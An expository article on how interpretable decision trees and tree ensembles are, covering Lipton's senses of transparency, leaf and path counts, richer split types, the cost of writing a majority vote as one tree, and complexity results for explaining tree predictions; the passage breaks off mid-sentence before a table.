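# Interpretability of decision trees and tree ensembles, and what makes a model simple enough to explain

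## Trees, ensembles and what it means to understand a model

A decision tree is a machine learning model that passes an input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, which holds the prediction. Trees became a standard tool in the 1980s and are still known as models a person can read, because anyone can trace a case through a small one by hand. An ensemble is a model that combines the predictions of many models, often hundreds of trees. Ensembles usually predict better than single trees, but tracing a case through one by hand is impractical.

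Very deep trees, trees whose tests involve arithmetic, and trees with neural networks inside them fall between small trees and large ensembles. Researchers disagree about where along this range a model stops being simple enough to explain. Some of the disagreement is about facts, which proofs and experiments can settle. But much of it comes from people using "understand" and "interpretable" to mean different things, so we need to distinguish those meanings first.

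### How a tree predicts

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. An invented tree for the job might look like this:

- More than two late payments in the past year?
  - Yes: are savings above 5,000 dollars?
    - Yes: will repay
    - No: will default
  - No: is income above 20,000 dollars?
    - Yes: will repay
    - No: does somebody guarantee the loan?
      - Yes: will repay
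      - No: will default

The end points are called leaves, and this tree has five. Its depth, the number of tests on the longest path from the top to a leaf, is three. The path length of an input is the number of tests applied to it. An applicant with one late payment and an income of 30,000 dollars reaches a leaf after two tests, so the tests on savings and a guarantor are not used. The difference between the size of the whole tree and the part used for one input is small here. It becomes very large in large trees, and much of the argument about interpretability depends on this difference.

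A learning algorithm normally builds the tree from past cases. It finds the test that best separates the outcomes (repaid or defaulted), splits the cases by that test, and repeats the search within each part until all the cases there have the same outcome or further splitting stops helping. Each leaf then predicts the most common class among the training cases that ended up in it or, if the tree predicts a number, the average of their values. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, describe the leaves as cutting the space of possible inputs into boxes, with every input in a box getting the same prediction.

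### From one tree to many

Small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree, which limits what a reader can learn about the world from any one tree. Breiman (2001), in his essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling, recalled that removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could give him a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases. Even a tree that the reader understands perfectly may therefore be only one of several about equally good accounts of the data.

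Ensemble methods make use of this instability. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced a procedure that draws N cases at random with replacement from a training set of N cases, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It grows a tree on that sample and then repeats the process, 50 times in Breiman's classification experiments. The trees vote on each new input, or the procedure averages their predictions if the target is a number. On his eleven classification data sets, bagging cut the error rate by between 6% and 77%. A random forest varies the trees further by letting the algorithm choose among only a few randomly picked features at each split. Boosting builds models in sequence, and lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe it as fitting each new model to the errors of the earlier ones.

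For a reader of the finished model, the differences in training matter less than the common form of the output. In the notation of Curth and colleagues, an ensemble of B trees predicts

$$F(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,T_b(x)$$

where $T_b(x)$ is the prediction of tree number b, one of the base models, and $w_b$ is its weight. A forest that averages gives every tree the weight 1/B; gradient boosting, the common modern form of boosting, uses other weights. Either way no single path leads to the answer. The input has to go down every tree, and only the vote or the sum counts.

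Curth and colleagues also show that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data, where a training case gets more weight the more often it shares a leaf with the new input. This description is short, but a reader working out a prediction by hand would still have to run the input through every tree to find the weights.

The gain in accuracy can be large. In a comparison that Breiman published in 2001, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the characters in a letter recognition task and a forest 3.4%. On a diabetes data set the error rates differed only slightly, at 25.3% and 24.2%. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, because untangling a vote of 100 trees is a "Herculean task". He based these grades on his judgement as an experienced statistician, not on a test of how well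 people understood the models. He concluded from them that simplicity and accuracy generally conflict. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, disagrees and calls the trade-off an artefact of how people design models. But his argument starts from premises about what interpretability is for a given "target entity", so it cannot settle the dispute for anyone who uses the word differently.

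### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two activities that are both often called interpretation. Transparency means understanding how a model works, as when a loan officer traces an applicant through the tree above. Post-hoc explanation means extracting useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. For a forest, one might find the past applicants most similar to the new one, or fit a small linear model that approximates the forest's predictions for applicants close to the new one. Lipton remarks that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this post-hoc sense, since nobody can inspect the brain processes behind a decision.

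Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it leaves the forest unchanged and so loses no accuracy. The danger is that an explanation can sound right but be wrong. Lipton compares this to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

People also differ in how much of a model they want to understand. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish global interpretability, which means understanding the entire trained model with all its decision paths, from local interpretability, which means understanding the result for one input and for small deviations from it. In their example, a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model may want to verify the calculation and argue about how much a small change in the facts about the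 client would change the score. The attorney can do both without knowing how the model treats everybody else. An auditor looking for bias does need to know that, as does a scientist who wants to learn which features govern galaxy formation, an example from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

Local understanding can be harder for some inputs than for others in the same tree. Slack and colleagues draw a tree in which one input reaches a leaf at depth 5 and another at depth 10, so the attorney for the second client has about twice as much to check.

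### Lipton's senses of transparency

Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability. In the strict version, a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time.

He notices that a tree's simulatability could be measured by the total size of the model or by the work of computing one prediction, and that the size may grow much faster than the work. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests, and any one input meets only ten of those tests. Checking a single decision is therefore easy, but knowing the whole model requires reading all 1,023 tests and keeping them in mind together.

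This leads to Lipton's best-known claim about trees, that no class of model is inherently interpretable and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, which is far less to read than the tree's 1,023 tests. But to compute one prediction, a person must do nine multiplications and nine additions and apply a nonlinear function at each hidden unit, while the tree requires only ten comparisons. The network is smaller overall, but for most people the tree takes less work per prediction. Lipton argues for his claim without testing it experimentally, and he doesn't specify the sizes at which a tree becomes less transparent than a network. He does think that "reasonable" time has limits, because human cognition is finite, and that people can therefore disagree about the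 threshold only within several orders of magnitude.

Decomposability, Lipton's term for transparency of the parts, requires that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Tests in a tree often meet this requirement, since a test can correspond to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". They fail it if the features are anonymous or heavily engineered. In the late 1970s Breiman studied delays in criminal cases in Colorado and showed a large decision tree to the assembled judges. One of its splits separated off District N, where cases took longer. On his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known those people in District N were dragging their feet. Breiman told this story to show how readable trees are. The judge had understood one test and connected it with something he already believed, but nothing in the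 story suggests that anyone there could have run the whole tree.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton explains that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, while deep networks have no such guarantee. He doesn't assess trees on this point. Their training procedure is easy to state, but Breiman's experience with removing 2 or 3% of the training data suggests that knowing the procedure tells us little about which tree it will produce.

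Later writers have kept this vocabulary and adjusted it. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2018 framework for judging explanations, treats simulatability as global understanding of the whole model and decomposability as global understanding of its modules. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) orders the senses into levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This fits poorly with Lipton's compact network, which a patient person can calculate by hand although its hidden units have no plain-language meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept, adopts the same three dimensions, and keeps its ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. A depth limit is a sensible guess at what a reader can manage, but it has to be tested.

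### Ways of testing the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can explain itself to people or be presented to them in terms they understand. They complain that much of the field judges interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they propose ordering evaluations by how close they come to real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the model on a real task. If a tree is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher should have doctors use it for diagnosis and check whether they catch more errors. A good baseline is how much an explanation from another person helps them. Such studies give the strongest evidence of success, but they are slow and expensive.

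Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. A researcher might ask them which of two explanations is better. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and must work out what the model will predict, whether or not that prediction is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Forward simulation tests simulatability directly, and experiments with human readers have relied on it heavily.

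Functionally-grounded evaluation compares models without human participants, using a proxy for human understanding such as the number of leaves. One line of theory goes further and counts a model as interpretable to the extent that a computer can find explanations of its decisions efficiently. Many papers use proxies because they are exact and easy to measure, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model or the measure. A paper that shrinks a tree from 60 leaves to 20 needs a different kind of evidence to show that readers understand the smaller tree better.

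### Trees that choose actions

The same questions arise in reinforcement learning, where a tree can control behaviour over time. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) describe the standard framework in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. At each step an agent observes a state, which is a description of its current situation, such as the position and speed of a car. It takes an action, such as pushing left or right, then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return. A decision tree can serve as a policy if its tests are about the state and its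 leaves hold actions. Kohler and colleagues apply both of Lipton's readings of simulatability to policies. The first is how hard it is for a person to reproduce the computation of one action, and the second is how hard it is to read the entire policy.

### Simple for whom

Even an agreed definition leaves open who needs to understand the model and for what task. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a decision at a hospital bedside allows little time for an explanation, while a scientist may be willing to spend days with a model. Expertise matters too. Domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist may care only that the decisions are fair. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises a philosophical argument by Zhou and Danks that interpretability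 isn't an intrinsic property of a model but depends on the audience. Engineers, users and the people a decision affects each have their own goals. A count of leaves or a proof about running time therefore bears on interpretability only once we know who the model should be simple for, and for which task.

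## How size, splits and the number of trees add to what must be read

### Leaves and paths

The simplest way to judge how much there is to read in a tree is to count its tests and leaves. Each yes/no test turns one leaf into two, so a tree with L leaves always has L − 1 tests. In the full tree of depth 10 discussed earlier, one prediction uses 10 of the 1,023 tests, or about 1%. An eleventh full level would roughly double the number of tests, to 2,047, but add only one test to each path, so checking one decision would take a tenth more work.

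A tree with 1,024 leaves has depth 10 only if it is balanced. It could instead be a long chain, in which every test either ends in a leaf or passes the input to the next test, and some inputs would then go through all 1,023 tests. A chain with only 11 leaves also has depth 10. Leaf count therefore doesn't determine path length, and Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) report both in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*. They use path length as a proxy for the effort of inspecting one decision and leaf count for the size of the whole model, but warn that neither alone establishes that people can interpret a tree.

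The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a tree that grows too large as no longer simulatable, only decomposable. By the counts above, a whole tree can stop being simulatable long before any single path becomes hard to follow.

A forest contains the tests of all its trees, so a hundred full trees of depth 10 contain 102,300 tests, and one prediction uses a thousand of them. Curth and colleagues prefer to measure a forest's complexity by its effective parameters, which reflect how much the model smooths the outcomes in the training data. By this measure, forests often make smoother predictions than their individual trees, and smoother predictions for new inputs than for the training cases. A forest with a hundred times as many leaves as a single tree can therefore be the simpler model in a statistical sense. This helps to explain why forests predict well, but it doesn't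 reduce the number of tests a person must read.

### Tests that do more work

The trees discussed so far compare one feature with one threshold at each step. A designer can shrink a tree by allowing richer tests, but some of the complexity may move into the tests rather than disappear.

An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. For the bank in the earlier example, a test might be whether income plus twice the savings, minus 3,000 dollars for each late payment, exceeds 25,000 dollars. Ordinary tests can only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase, and each step requires another test. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, still consider oblique trees difficult to interpret on most data sets, because each test involves so many features. They make an exception for tests on two features, since one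 can draw the boundary as a line on a plot.

Their proposal keeps each test to one feature but uses a curve of any shape, called a shape function, to send values left or right. A single test can then separate applicants under 25 or over 60 from everyone else, which would take two threshold tests. On a toy data set with two features, two shape tests replace six threshold tests, and the tree's depth falls from four to two.

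Upadhya and Cohen also prove that the saving can be arbitrarily large. They take a single feature whose range is divided into many intervals, with the correct answer switching at regular boundaries. A shape-function tree needs a fixed number of tests however many intervals there are, while a threshold tree needs tests in proportion to the number of intervals. But the curve in the shape test has to change sides at every boundary where the threshold tree had a test, so the reader has just as many boundaries to take in. The layout is better, because all the boundaries for the feature now lie on one graph. Upadhya and Cohen argue that repeated tests of one feature along a path make it hard to see what the model has learned about that feature. This seems right, but a leaf count now leaves out part of the model. Their training algorithm builds each shape function from a small decision tree inside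 the node, whose leaves the count omits.

Their later work takes account of this. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, present an algorithm that searches for the best shape-function tree, and the quantity it minimises charges for both kinds of complexity:

$$\text{errors} + \sum_{v} \left(\lambda + \alpha K_v\right)$$

Each test v adds λ to the sum, plus α for each of its $K_v$ cut points, which are the values where the shape function changes sides. A test with one cut point is an ordinary threshold.

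A comparison on five data sets tested trees that allow one, two or three cut points per test. On Avila, which has ten features and twelve classes, a tree with two cut points per test needed 25 leaves to match the training accuracy of a 35-leaf tree with one. On Rice, which has seven features and two classes, a tree with two cut points per test needed 20 leaves to match a 40-leaf tree with one. The effect was smaller on the other three data sets, and adding a third cut point helped less than adding the second.

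It is less clear whether the total number of cut points fell, because the comparison counts leaves. If we take the leaf counts at face value, the smaller Avila tree has 24 tests with one or two cut points each, for a total between 24 and 48, while the threshold tree has 34. The total fell only if fewer than ten of the 24 tests use a second cut point. On Rice, the total did fall, though perhaps by just one, because the smaller tree has between 19 and 38 cut points and the threshold tree has 39. A reader may still prefer the smaller tree in both cases. A test for whether blood pressure lies between 90 and 140 has two cut points, and most people would find it easier than two separate tests in different parts of a tree, though this is a guess that counting can't confirm.

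At equal depth, extra cut points raise training accuracy only slightly. Averaged over 24 data sets at a maximum depth of four, it was 87.28% with one cut point per test, 87.75% with up to two and 87.90% with up to three. A full tree of that depth has 15 tests, so gaining about 0.6 percentage points could increase the number of cut points from 15 to 45.

A multiway test divides one feature into several intervals, each with its own branch, such as low, middle and high income. Using these tests can shorten a tree's paths but add leaves. Park and colleagues trained multiway trees with a depth limit of four on 21 data sets. Predictions took 2.95 tests, against 3.42 for CART, the standard method that picks one split at a time. But the multiway trees had twice as many leaves, 20.6 against 10.3. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, was slightly higher at 0.832 against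 0.822. The difference in leaves was much larger on some data sets, such as the MAGIC telescope data, where the multiway tree averaged 77 leaves and the CART tree about 15.

To isolate the effect of branching, Park and colleagues varied the largest permitted number of branches and held the other settings fixed:

| Branches per test, at most | Leaves | Mean path length | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
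| 2 | 9.5 | 3.22 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 3.12 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 3.09 | 0.832 |

Going from two branches to three saves a tenth of a test per prediction, and each remaining test takes a little more work because the reader has to find the right interval among three. The change improves accuracy but helps the reader very little. Leaf count is a fairer measure for these trees than for shape-function trees. A test with b branches has b − 1 cut points, so a tree with L leaves has L − 1 in total, just as a binary tree does. A shape function can send several separate intervals down the same branch, so its cut points can outnumber the leaves.

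Richer tests therefore affect a tree's size in different ways. Oblique and shape-function tests can reduce the number of leaves, but they make each test more complicated. Multiway tests mainly fit more leaves into a given depth. A comparison of trees with different kinds of test has to state both the number of tests and their size.

### A majority vote as one tree

A combination of trees can also express a great deal with few parts, and a small example allows an exact count. The example has an odd number n of yes/no features and one tree for each feature. Each tree has a single test and predicts the value of its feature. The ensemble predicts by majority vote, which requires m = (n + 1)/2 votes. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023) study this ensemble among others in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*.

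With three features, a single tree can reproduce the vote as follows:

- Is feature 1 yes?
  - Yes: is feature 2 yes?
    - Yes: predict yes
    - No: is feature 3 yes?
      - Yes: predict yes
      - No: predict no
  - No: is feature 2 yes?
    - Yes: is feature 3 yes?
      - Yes: predict yes
      - No: predict no
    - No: predict no

This tree has six leaves, the same number as the three small trees have between them. The equality doesn't last. For n features, the smallest single tree that tests one feature at a time and always agrees with the vote has

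$$2\binom{n}{m}$$

leaves, where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose m features out of n.

The first step of the proof is that every leaf that predicts yes has at least m yes answers on its path. Suppose one had fewer. An input that matches the answers on that path and has no for every other feature would reach this leaf, so the tree would predict yes. But the input has fewer than m yes values, so the vote is no and the tree is wrong.

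There are $\binom{n}{m}$ inputs with exactly m yes values, just enough to win the vote. Each reaches a yes-leaf, and since that leaf requires at least m yes answers, the path to it must test every feature on which the input has a yes. Two different inputs of this kind can't share a leaf, because the path would then require a yes on every feature where either input has one. That is more than m features, and each input has only m yes values. So the tree needs at least $\binom{n}{m}$ yes-leaves. By the same argument with yes and no swapped, it also needs at least $\binom{n}{m}$ no-leaves, and the two counts add up to the total above.

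One tree of exactly this size tests the features in a fixed order and stops as soon as m answers agree, as the tree for three features does. If we take any yes-leaf of this tree and fill in no for the features its path didn't reach, we get an input with exactly m yes values. Different leaves give different inputs, so there are at most $\binom{n}{m}$ yes-leaves and, by symmetry, at most that many no-leaves.

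| Features and one-test trees (n) | Leaves in the whole ensemble | Leaves in the smallest single tree | Tests per prediction in that tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 to 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 to 5 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 | 6 to 11 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 | 11 to 21 |

Adding two features to the vote multiplies the size of the single tree by a factor that approaches four. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) gives a much lower figure, using a coarser argument. It starts from the same observation about yes-leaves, which implies that each one leaves at most (n − 1)/2 features free and so covers at most $2^{(n-1)/2}$ inputs. The vote is yes for $2^{n-1}$ inputs, and dividing gives at least $2^{(n-1)/2}$ yes-leaves. For 21 features, that is at least 1,024 yes-leaves, while the true minimum is 352,716. The estimate is low because it treats every leaf as if it covered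 as many inputs as possible, when most leaves lie at the end of longer paths and cover far fewer.

In a proof, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) uses a general method for merging any forest into one tree. The method attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, and finally labels each leaf with the outcome of the vote. The number of leaves is at most the product of the original trees' leaf counts. For 21 one-test trees this gives $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million leaves, three times as many as necessary, because the merged tree goes on testing after the vote is decided. For a hundred trees with eight leaves each, the limit is $8^{100}$, a number with 91 digits. A real forest would need fewer leaves because many combinations are impossible (no applicant has an income above 50,000 dollars in one tree and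 below 20,000 in another), but in general the merged tree would still be too large to read.

A merged tree always exists, but the usual procedure for growing trees won't always produce it. Curth and colleagues mean trees grown by that procedure when they claim that forests and trees differ in the functions they can represent. With two training cases, a fully grown tree predicts one of the two outcomes at every point. Two such trees can split the space in different places, and where they disagree, their average is halfway between the outcomes. A single tree could have an extra leaf with the halfway value, but the usual procedure wouldn't create that leaf because no training case falls in it.

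Between one tree and n trees there is a middle ground. Akutsu and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kumano and Akutsu on how many nodes (tests and leaves together) are necessary when T trees have to reproduce the majority vote on n features. The number grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{2^n}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/(T+1)}$$

For T = 1, this bound grows at the same rate as the exact count above. With three trees, the exponent is one half, so the bound is roughly the square root of the bound for one tree, but still exponential in n.

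Removing only a few trees makes the remaining ones grow much less. Akutsu and colleagues show that n − 2 trees can reproduce the vote of n trees if each may grow to a size on the order of n², and n − 4 trees can do so if each may grow to the order of n³. In their construction, each remaining tree starts by testing as many features as there are trees to remove (two in the first case, four in the second), and the subtrees below these tests adjust the number of votes still needed. Because the remaining trees are larger, an ensemble with fewer trees may not leave less to read.

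This construction relies on each original tree being a single test. With larger trees, it can produce trees whose size grows exponentially with the number of original trees. Akutsu and colleagues avoid this growth by allowing some errors, but their guarantee is weak. If two trees are removed and the new forest may disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs, their bound on the size of each new tree is on the order of $r^{21}$, where $r$ is the size of the largest original tree.

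### The same vote as a points score

Anybody can apply the vote of 21 features without a computer, even though a tree needs 705,432 leaves to represent it. They count the yes answers and predict yes if there are at least 11. That rule is the entire model, and readers can use it to work out what would change a decision. For example, someone with 15 yes answers would still get a yes if any four of them changed to no.

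The count of leaves is correct, but it measures how hard it is to write the vote as a tree of one-feature tests. An oblique tree can express the same model with two leaves and a single test of whether the sum of the features is at least 11. Even the large tree is workable for checking a single decision, because each path contains between 11 and 21 tests, and the ensemble contains 21. Only a reader who wants to understand the whole model from the tree has to read all 705,432 leaves, and that reader would find the score easier to understand.

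A large equivalent tree therefore doesn't prove that an ensemble is hard to understand. The example doesn't show that ensembles are generally easy to understand either, because each of its trees uses only one feature, so the votes can be added up as points per feature. In an ordinary forest, each vote depends on a combination of features, and no table of points per feature reproduces the result. Even finding a short explanation of one prediction can be computationally hard for such forests.

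Boosting with one-test trees keeps the convenient property and allows more than equal votes. Suppose one tree adds 0.2 to an applicant's score if income is above 20,000 dollars, another adds 0.3 above 35,000, and a third adds 0.1 above 60,000. A reader can combine the three into a staircase that starts at 0 and rises to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Doing this for every feature turns the whole ensemble into

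$$F(x) = c + \sum_{j} g_j(x_j)$$

where c is a constant and $g_j$ is the staircase for feature j. A thousand such trees on ten features come to ten graphs. More trees can add steps to the graphs, but they can't add graphs. Statisticians call a sum of one curve per feature a generalized additive model, and Upadhya and Cohen count this class among the interpretable ones because a user can look at each curve separately.

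*Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an essay built around simulated data, concludes that interactions between features are the main cause of uninterpretable tree ensembles, so depth matters more than the number of trees. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. A tree with one test can't express this, but a tree of depth two can, because the effect of its second test can depend on the result of the first.

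Whether a model needs interactions can depend on the scale of its predictions. In an example from the essay, a small red gemstone costs 100 dollars, a small blue one 200, a big red one 300 and a big blue one 600. A model that adds effects in dollars starts at 100 and adds 100 for blue, 200 for big and another 200 for stones that are both, which requires trees of depth two. If the effects multiply, blue doubles the price and big triples it, so one-test trees are enough and the model can be read off two graphs.

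Poor training can also make deeper trees look necessary. In one simulation, the target was the number of heads in ten coin flips plus noise, so it contained no interactions. At a low learning rate, which limits how much each new tree contributes, one-test trees had an average error of 1.09 and trees of depth three had an average error of 0.85. With the best learning rate for each depth, one-test trees did better, with an error of 0.788 against 0.816. Someone who kept the low learning rate and varied only the depth would have chosen the less readable model.

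Another simulation added up three hidden quantities, each the product of several simple effects. Trees of depth three had an error of 2.02, against 2.94 for one-test trees, and doubling the number of one-test trees did not noticeably reduce their error. But a formula with the right structure and 15 coefficients also had an error of 2.02. The essay uses artificial data sets to prove that such cases exist, so we can't tell from them how often real ensembles are deeper than they need to be. According to the essay, some problems also have no readable solution, for instance when important features are missing from the data and the model has to infer them from the others.

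When features interact, the number of graphs to read rises quickly with tree depth. An ensemble of trees of depth two is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features, so a reader can view each term as a heatmap. With 20 features, there are up to 190 pairs. At depth three, there can be 1,140 combinations of three features, and a two-dimensional plot cannot fully show any of them.

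## Proofs about explaining a single decision tree

Leaf counts and path lengths measure how much a person has to read. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, instead proposed measuring how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's predictions. Under this approach, known as computational interpretability, a class of models is more interpretable if the answers take less computation. The researchers wanted to find out whether any provable result supports common beliefs, such as that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks.

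### Five questions about a prediction

We return to the loan tree from the beginning, with an applicant who has one late payment, an income of 30,000 dollars, savings of 8,000 dollars and no guarantor. The tree tests late payments, then income, and predicts that she will repay. We treat each test as a yes-or-no feature, as most of these proofs do. Barceló and colleagues studied the first four questions below, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) added the fifth.

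- Is a given set of features a sufficient reason, meaning that their values fix the prediction whatever the other features are? Her few late payments and her income together are sufficient. Her income alone isn't, because somebody with the same income, many late payments and low savings would get "will default".
- What is the smallest sufficient reason? Here it has two features, and there are two sets of that size. One is late payments and income. The other is savings and income, because her savings would secure the prediction if she had many late payments, and her income secures it if she has few.
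- What is the smallest change that flips the prediction? An income below 20,000 dollars would do it, since she has no guarantor. A set of features whose change can alter the prediction is a contrastive reason.
- If we fix some features, how many combinations of the others (called completions) keep the prediction? With only her few late payments fixed, eight combinations remain, and six of them lead to "will repay".
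- How much did each feature contribute? Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

The Shapley value of feature i, in a model with n features, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where N is the set of all features and v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary at random. The formula averages how much the prediction rises when feature i becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. If "will repay" counts as 1 and all combinations are equally likely, income gets 0.29, savings 0.13, late payments 0.04 and the missing guarantor −0.08. Savings get three times as much credit as late payments, although the tree never tested this applicant's savings. They matter in the formula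 because it also considers people with many late payments.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, which here is mainly the model. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. For a tree with 1,000 nodes, the square is a million steps, which a computer finishes in a moment. By contrast, an algorithm that tries every subset of the features has about a million subsets to try with 20 features and about $10^{30}$ with 100.

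A yes/no problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is in coNP if every no answer has such evidence, such as a counterexample. The complete problems of a class are its hardest, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

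For problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even checking a proposed answer can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a neural network is one example, because confirming that a proposed set of features is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample. The class #P contains problems that involve counting solutions instead of deciding whether one exists. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in #P are harder than those at the second level.

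The results for trees and linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, are as follows:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P |
| Find a smallest change that flips the prediction | P | P |
| Count the completions that keep the prediction | P | #P-complete |
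| Compute Shapley values (independent features) | P | #P-complete |

The easy results for trees depend on every input reaching exactly one leaf. To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, a program walks down the tree and takes both branches whenever a test concerns a feature outside the set. If all the leaves it reaches have the same prediction, the set is sufficient. To find the smallest change that would flip the prediction, it can go through the leaves with the other prediction and count how many answers on the path to each one differ from the applicant's. To count completions, it adds up the number of inputs at each leaf, and no input gets counted twice.

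Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder because the program has to choose among sets of features, and there may be exponentially many. Barceló and colleagues proved that it is hard by translating an NP-complete problem about networks into a question about trees. The problem is to decide whether a network has k nodes such that every other node is one step away from at least one of them.

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if the question falls into a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. By this definition, trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all four of their questions. Linear models do better than trees on smallest sufficient reasons, but trees do better on counting, so neither is more interpretable overall. The ranking therefore depends on the question, which they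 list among the limitations of their approach.

### Redundant tests on a path

Since a tree already provides a path for every prediction, one might think that the path is the explanation. But a path can contain tests that made no difference. Suppose a tree predicts yes if x1 or x2 is yes, and tests x1 first:

- Is x1 yes?
  - Yes: predict yes
  - No: is x2 yes?
    - Yes: predict yes
    - No: predict no

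An input with x1 = no and x2 = yes goes through both tests, but x2 = yes is sufficient on its own. The loan tree contains the same pattern. An applicant with few late payments, a low income and a guarantor goes through three tests before reaching "will repay". If the bank read out the path to explain its decision, it would list his low income among the reasons he got the loan, although he would also have got it with a higher income.

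A path can contain any number of redundant tests. Suppose a tree checks a hundred yes-or-no features in turn and predicts yes as soon as one of them is yes. If only the last feature of an input is yes, its path has a hundred tests, but that feature alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction.

Learned trees can also contain redundant features, though the extent varies widely. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) reports redundant features in 80% of the 20 paths in a tree for classifying mushrooms, but in none of the 61 paths in a tree for recognising handwritten digits. A later study by the same researchers, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), reports that removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees learned with one of the two programs it used.

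A program can find a minimal sufficient reason by starting with a sufficient set of features, such as those on the path, and trying to drop each one in turn. It leaves a feature out if the rest are still sufficient. Removing any feature from the final set would make it insufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may still exist. For example, a model might predict yes when A holds or when B and C both hold. If all three hold, A alone is a minimal sufficient reason, and so are B and C together. A program that starts with all three and drops A first will end up with the larger set.

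A single prediction can also have too many minimal reasons to list. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) constructs a tree with seven features and 21 nodes. When all seven values are yes, the prediction can change only if x7 changes or if both features change in one of the pairs x1 and x2, x3 and x4, or x5 and x6. A minimal reason must therefore contain x7 and one feature from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. Each further pair adds six nodes to the tree and doubles the number of reasons. With 20 pairs, the tree has 123 nodes and this one prediction has more than a million minimal reasons, all equally correct and the same size.

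The path is still an accurate record of how the tree reached its prediction, which is what a defence attorney needs to verify a calculation. A client who wants to know which facts about him mattered is better served by a minimal sufficient reason. Park and colleagues, who measure path length, accept that a complete path need not be a minimal explanation.

### Different trees with the same predictions

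Redundant tests come from the order in which a tree tests features, and another order would often give the same predictions. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same prediction for every possible input. For example, a tree for "x1 and x2" can test either feature first without changing its predictions.

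To see how common this is, they collected all trees of depth three or less that were nearly as good as the best one on four data sets. They judged the trees by their error rate plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, and kept every tree within 0.02 of the best. Then they removed trees with pointless last splits, where both leaves predict the same thing, and finally all remaining duplicates:

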